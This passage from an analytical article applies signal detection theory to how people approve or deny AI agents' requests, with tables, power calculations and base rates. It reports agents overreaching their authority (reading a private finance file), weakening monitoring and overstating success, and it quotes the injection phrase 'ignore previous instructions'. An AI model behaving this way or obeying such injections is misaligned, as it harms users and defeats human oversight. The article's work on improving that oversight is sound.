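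Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread for a bell curve. If it is zero, she can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Bias is the distance from the midpoint between the averages to her threshold. A positive bias means she leans towards approving. In the earlier example, the trusting and wary users both have a sensitivity of 0, but the trusting user has a bias of 1.28 and the wary user has a bias of 0. The discerning user has a sensitivity of 2.49 and a bias of 0.40.

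The same calculation works for Hossain and colleagues' counts if each denial counts as a detection. With the conventional prompt, people denied 10 of 120 harmless requests (8.3%). On a bell curve, 8.3% of cases lie more than 1.38 standard deviations above the average, so the threshold was 1.38 standard deviations above the harmless average. People denied 45% of the harmful requests, which puts the threshold 0.13 above the harmful average. The two averages are therefore about 1.26 apart. Their midpoint is 0.63 above the harmless average, so the threshold is 0.75 above the midpoint.

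| Prompt | Harmful requests denied | Harmless requests denied | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias towards approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 54 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 68 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Event log | 81 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Stated consequence | 91 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The fullest prompt seems to have improved people's judgment and also made them more willing to refuse requests. If people with the conventional prompt had only become more cautious, denying 14.2% of harmless requests as those with the fullest prompt did, they would have caught about 57% of the harmful ones instead of 45%. Better judgment would explain the rest of the rise, from 57% to 76%.

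The evidence for more caution is stronger than the evidence for better judgment. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in bias and about zero to 1.1 for the gain in sensitivity. Accounting for each person having made 12 decisions would probably widen both intervals.

Sensitivity can also vary with caution, although the theory assumes the two are independent. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, researchers told professional screeners to flag bags more readily, and their measured d′ fell. If approval decisions behave the same way, greater caution would lower d′, so it can't explain the rise in Hossain and colleagues' study and may have hidden part of it. A designer should therefore publish the four counts with d′ so that others can try different assumptions.

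### When harmful requests are rare

Half of the requests in that study were harmful. The table shows the results to expect from the fullest prompt if a smaller share were harmful and people still denied 75.8% of harmful requests and 14.2% of harmless ones.

| Harmful requests per 1,000 | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests denied | Share of denials that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 379 | 71 | 84% |
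| 50 | 38 | 135 | 22% |
| 10 | 7.6 | 140 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 142 | 0.5% |

If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the user would have a 76% chance of catching it but would also deny about 142 harmless ones. Few people would keep refusing that often when almost every refusal was a mistake. They would probably start approving more requests, including more of the harmful ones.

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found a similar effect in simulated office email. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed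 at the 1% rate, though each participant at that rate received only three.

Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox" because software that removes most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest. This applies to software that blocks attacks but still asks the user about every harmless action. It doesn't apply to a reviewing model like auto mode's, which also screens out most of the harmless requests.

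*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The shift was greater in studies where people learned after each trial whether they were right. The average shift may be exaggerated, since the more precise studies found smaller shifts.

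These results allow a rough correction to the table. A rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to moving the threshold by 0.95 standard deviations. If the threshold for the fullest prompt moved that far and sensitivity stayed the same, people would catch about 40% of harmful requests instead of 76%. With one harmful request in 1,000, they would also deny about 21 harmless ones instead of 142. The table therefore probably overstates both how many attacks people would catch and how much legitimate work they would block.

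Reading a payment request differs from searching a picture, and an office manager may wait weeks to learn that she approved a fraudulent one. That delay could weaken the effect. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even broadened their idea of a target as targets became rarer. A test should therefore give participants only the feedback they would get in normal use.

The effect could also be stronger than the correction assumes, because one in 1,000 is rarer than most studies have tested. Caruso and colleagues found that most studies used rates between 2% and 5%. Players of an airport-security game found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). The game's rates describe how often particular kinds of item appeared,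 so they resemble the rate of a rare type of fraud more than a low overall rate of harmful requests.

One cause may be that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If that applies to approval prompts, a prompt that people fully understand in a short test could still fail in everyday use.

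Adding artificial targets may help people notice rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searching for a rare letter missed it less often when the researchers mixed in trials with known targets and told them afterwards how they had done. When there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. An agent could similarly show the user an occasional fake request to change bank details and explain it once they responded. This would also measure how well the prompt works after release, but practice with fake bank requests might not help the user notice a leaked document.

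### How many decisions a test needs

Small studies often can't distinguish two good designs. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved 32.5% of harmful requests with the event log and 24.2% with the stated consequence. Suppose a designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. The usual approximation for the number of harmful decisions in each group is:

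(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.325 × 0.675 + 0.242 × 0.758) ÷ 0.0833² ≈ 455

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two approval rates would vary by chance, and the last term is the difference squared. With 120 harmful decisions per group, the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

Repeated decisions by the same person add less information than decisions by different people, because a participant who is careless once is likely to be careless again. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1 and each person judges six harmful requests, the number of decisions needed grows by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.1, or 1.5. Each group then needs about 683 harmful decisions from 114 people, compared with the study's 20 people per group.

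Showing that a design doesn't block legitimate work can take even more data. If the true approval rate for legitimate work were about 87% with both prompts, each group would need about 725 decisions on legitimate work to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of five percentage points, again before allowing for repeated decisions.

Testing at realistic base rates takes many prompts. If one request in 100 is harmful, collecting 455 decisions on harmful requests takes 45,500 prompts per group. At one in 1,000, it takes 455,000. Anthropic avoided the problem of repeated decisions by showing each of its 1,053 testers one dangerous command, but this takes many people. A less demanding approach is to test at several base rates, such as 20%, 5% and 1%, and see how quickly performance falls. Hossain and colleagues also recommend varying the share of harmful requests.

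### A very large sample with the wrong base rate

A large test can still be unrealistic. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on an online game in which people approve or deny a programming agent's commands under time pressure. The game recorded more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

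The game is good evidence about which threats are hardest to spot. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of commands that went beyond the task, such as reading a file of passwords. They did worst on "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server, but players approved the command 64.7% of the time. Across three commands of this kind, they missed the threat 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran harmful code. Players made 9,482 decisions about the three commands, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

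The results also show why the legitimate approval rate matters. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time.

But the game can't show how often programmers miss threats at work. Players had chosen to play, were racing a clock, and knew that they were being tested and that threats were common. Another million runs wouldn't make the game more like ordinary work. Anthropic's testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring and saw one dangerous command each, caught 13.6% of those commands, while the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats in the game. The commands and participants differed, so test conditions may not explain the whole gap, but its size suggests that conditions can change the result considerably. The game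 also tested only one prompt design, so it can't compare designs, and its runs averaged about ten decisions, which is too few to measure fatigue over weeks.

### How often attacks and overreach happen

A designer choosing a realistic base rate needs to know how often agents meet attacks and how often they overreach on their own. The best evidence on attacks comes from the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion pages for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and then checked the matches. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. An agent that read 200 randomly chosen pages a day would meet one of these pages about every 20 months.

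This could be an underestimate, because the search missed injections in unusual wording. But site operators had written about 80% of the injections, often to protect their content or expose automated visitors rather than to attack users. A common one told the model to return random numbers. Models also rarely obeyed the injections. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate was about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

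Searching by phrase also produces many false alarms. More than half of the matches on these pages were not injections, and many of the matches in Google's own scan came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

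None of this gives a rate for the office manager, because scans of public pages don't cover private email. A criminal who wants Harlow's payment will email her directly instead of waiting for her agent to find his web page.

Evidence on overreach, where an agent goes beyond its authority, is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues ran 286 tasks with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent systems. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. In one run, an agent asked to find a sales target in its workspace searched elsewhere on the computer and read a private finance file. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. In 87 matched pairs, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%), so a test that includes only malicious injections would miss much of the overreach.

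Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test tasks. They built the tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overreached, added pressure to do so, and left the forbidden action technically possible. The rate is useful for comparing agents in difficult situations, but it doesn't measure how often agents overreach in ordinary use, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them.

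Two sources on programming come closer to ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used language models to judge 8,600 real sessions. In the public part of the data, agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions and severely overstated their success in 1.8%. OpenAI's monitoring of tens of millions of internal coding runs produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests (SecurityBrief New Zealand).

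These rates are per session or run, whereas an approval prompt concerns one action. If 2% of sessions contained one severe action among 100 harmless ones, only about one action in 5,000 would be harmful. Real examples are also hard to collect. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overreach for its tests of auto mode, all from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. A collection like this leaves out cases that nobody noticed.

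Which design is better can depend on the base rate of harmful requests, which is uncertain. The earlier estimate of when the fullest prompt is worth its extra reading time left out the cost of wrongly denying harmless requests. With the same $4,180 loss and $30 an hour, and one harmful request in 100, the fullest prompt is better than the conventional one if each wrong denial costs less than about $221. At one in 1,000, that limit falls to about $20.
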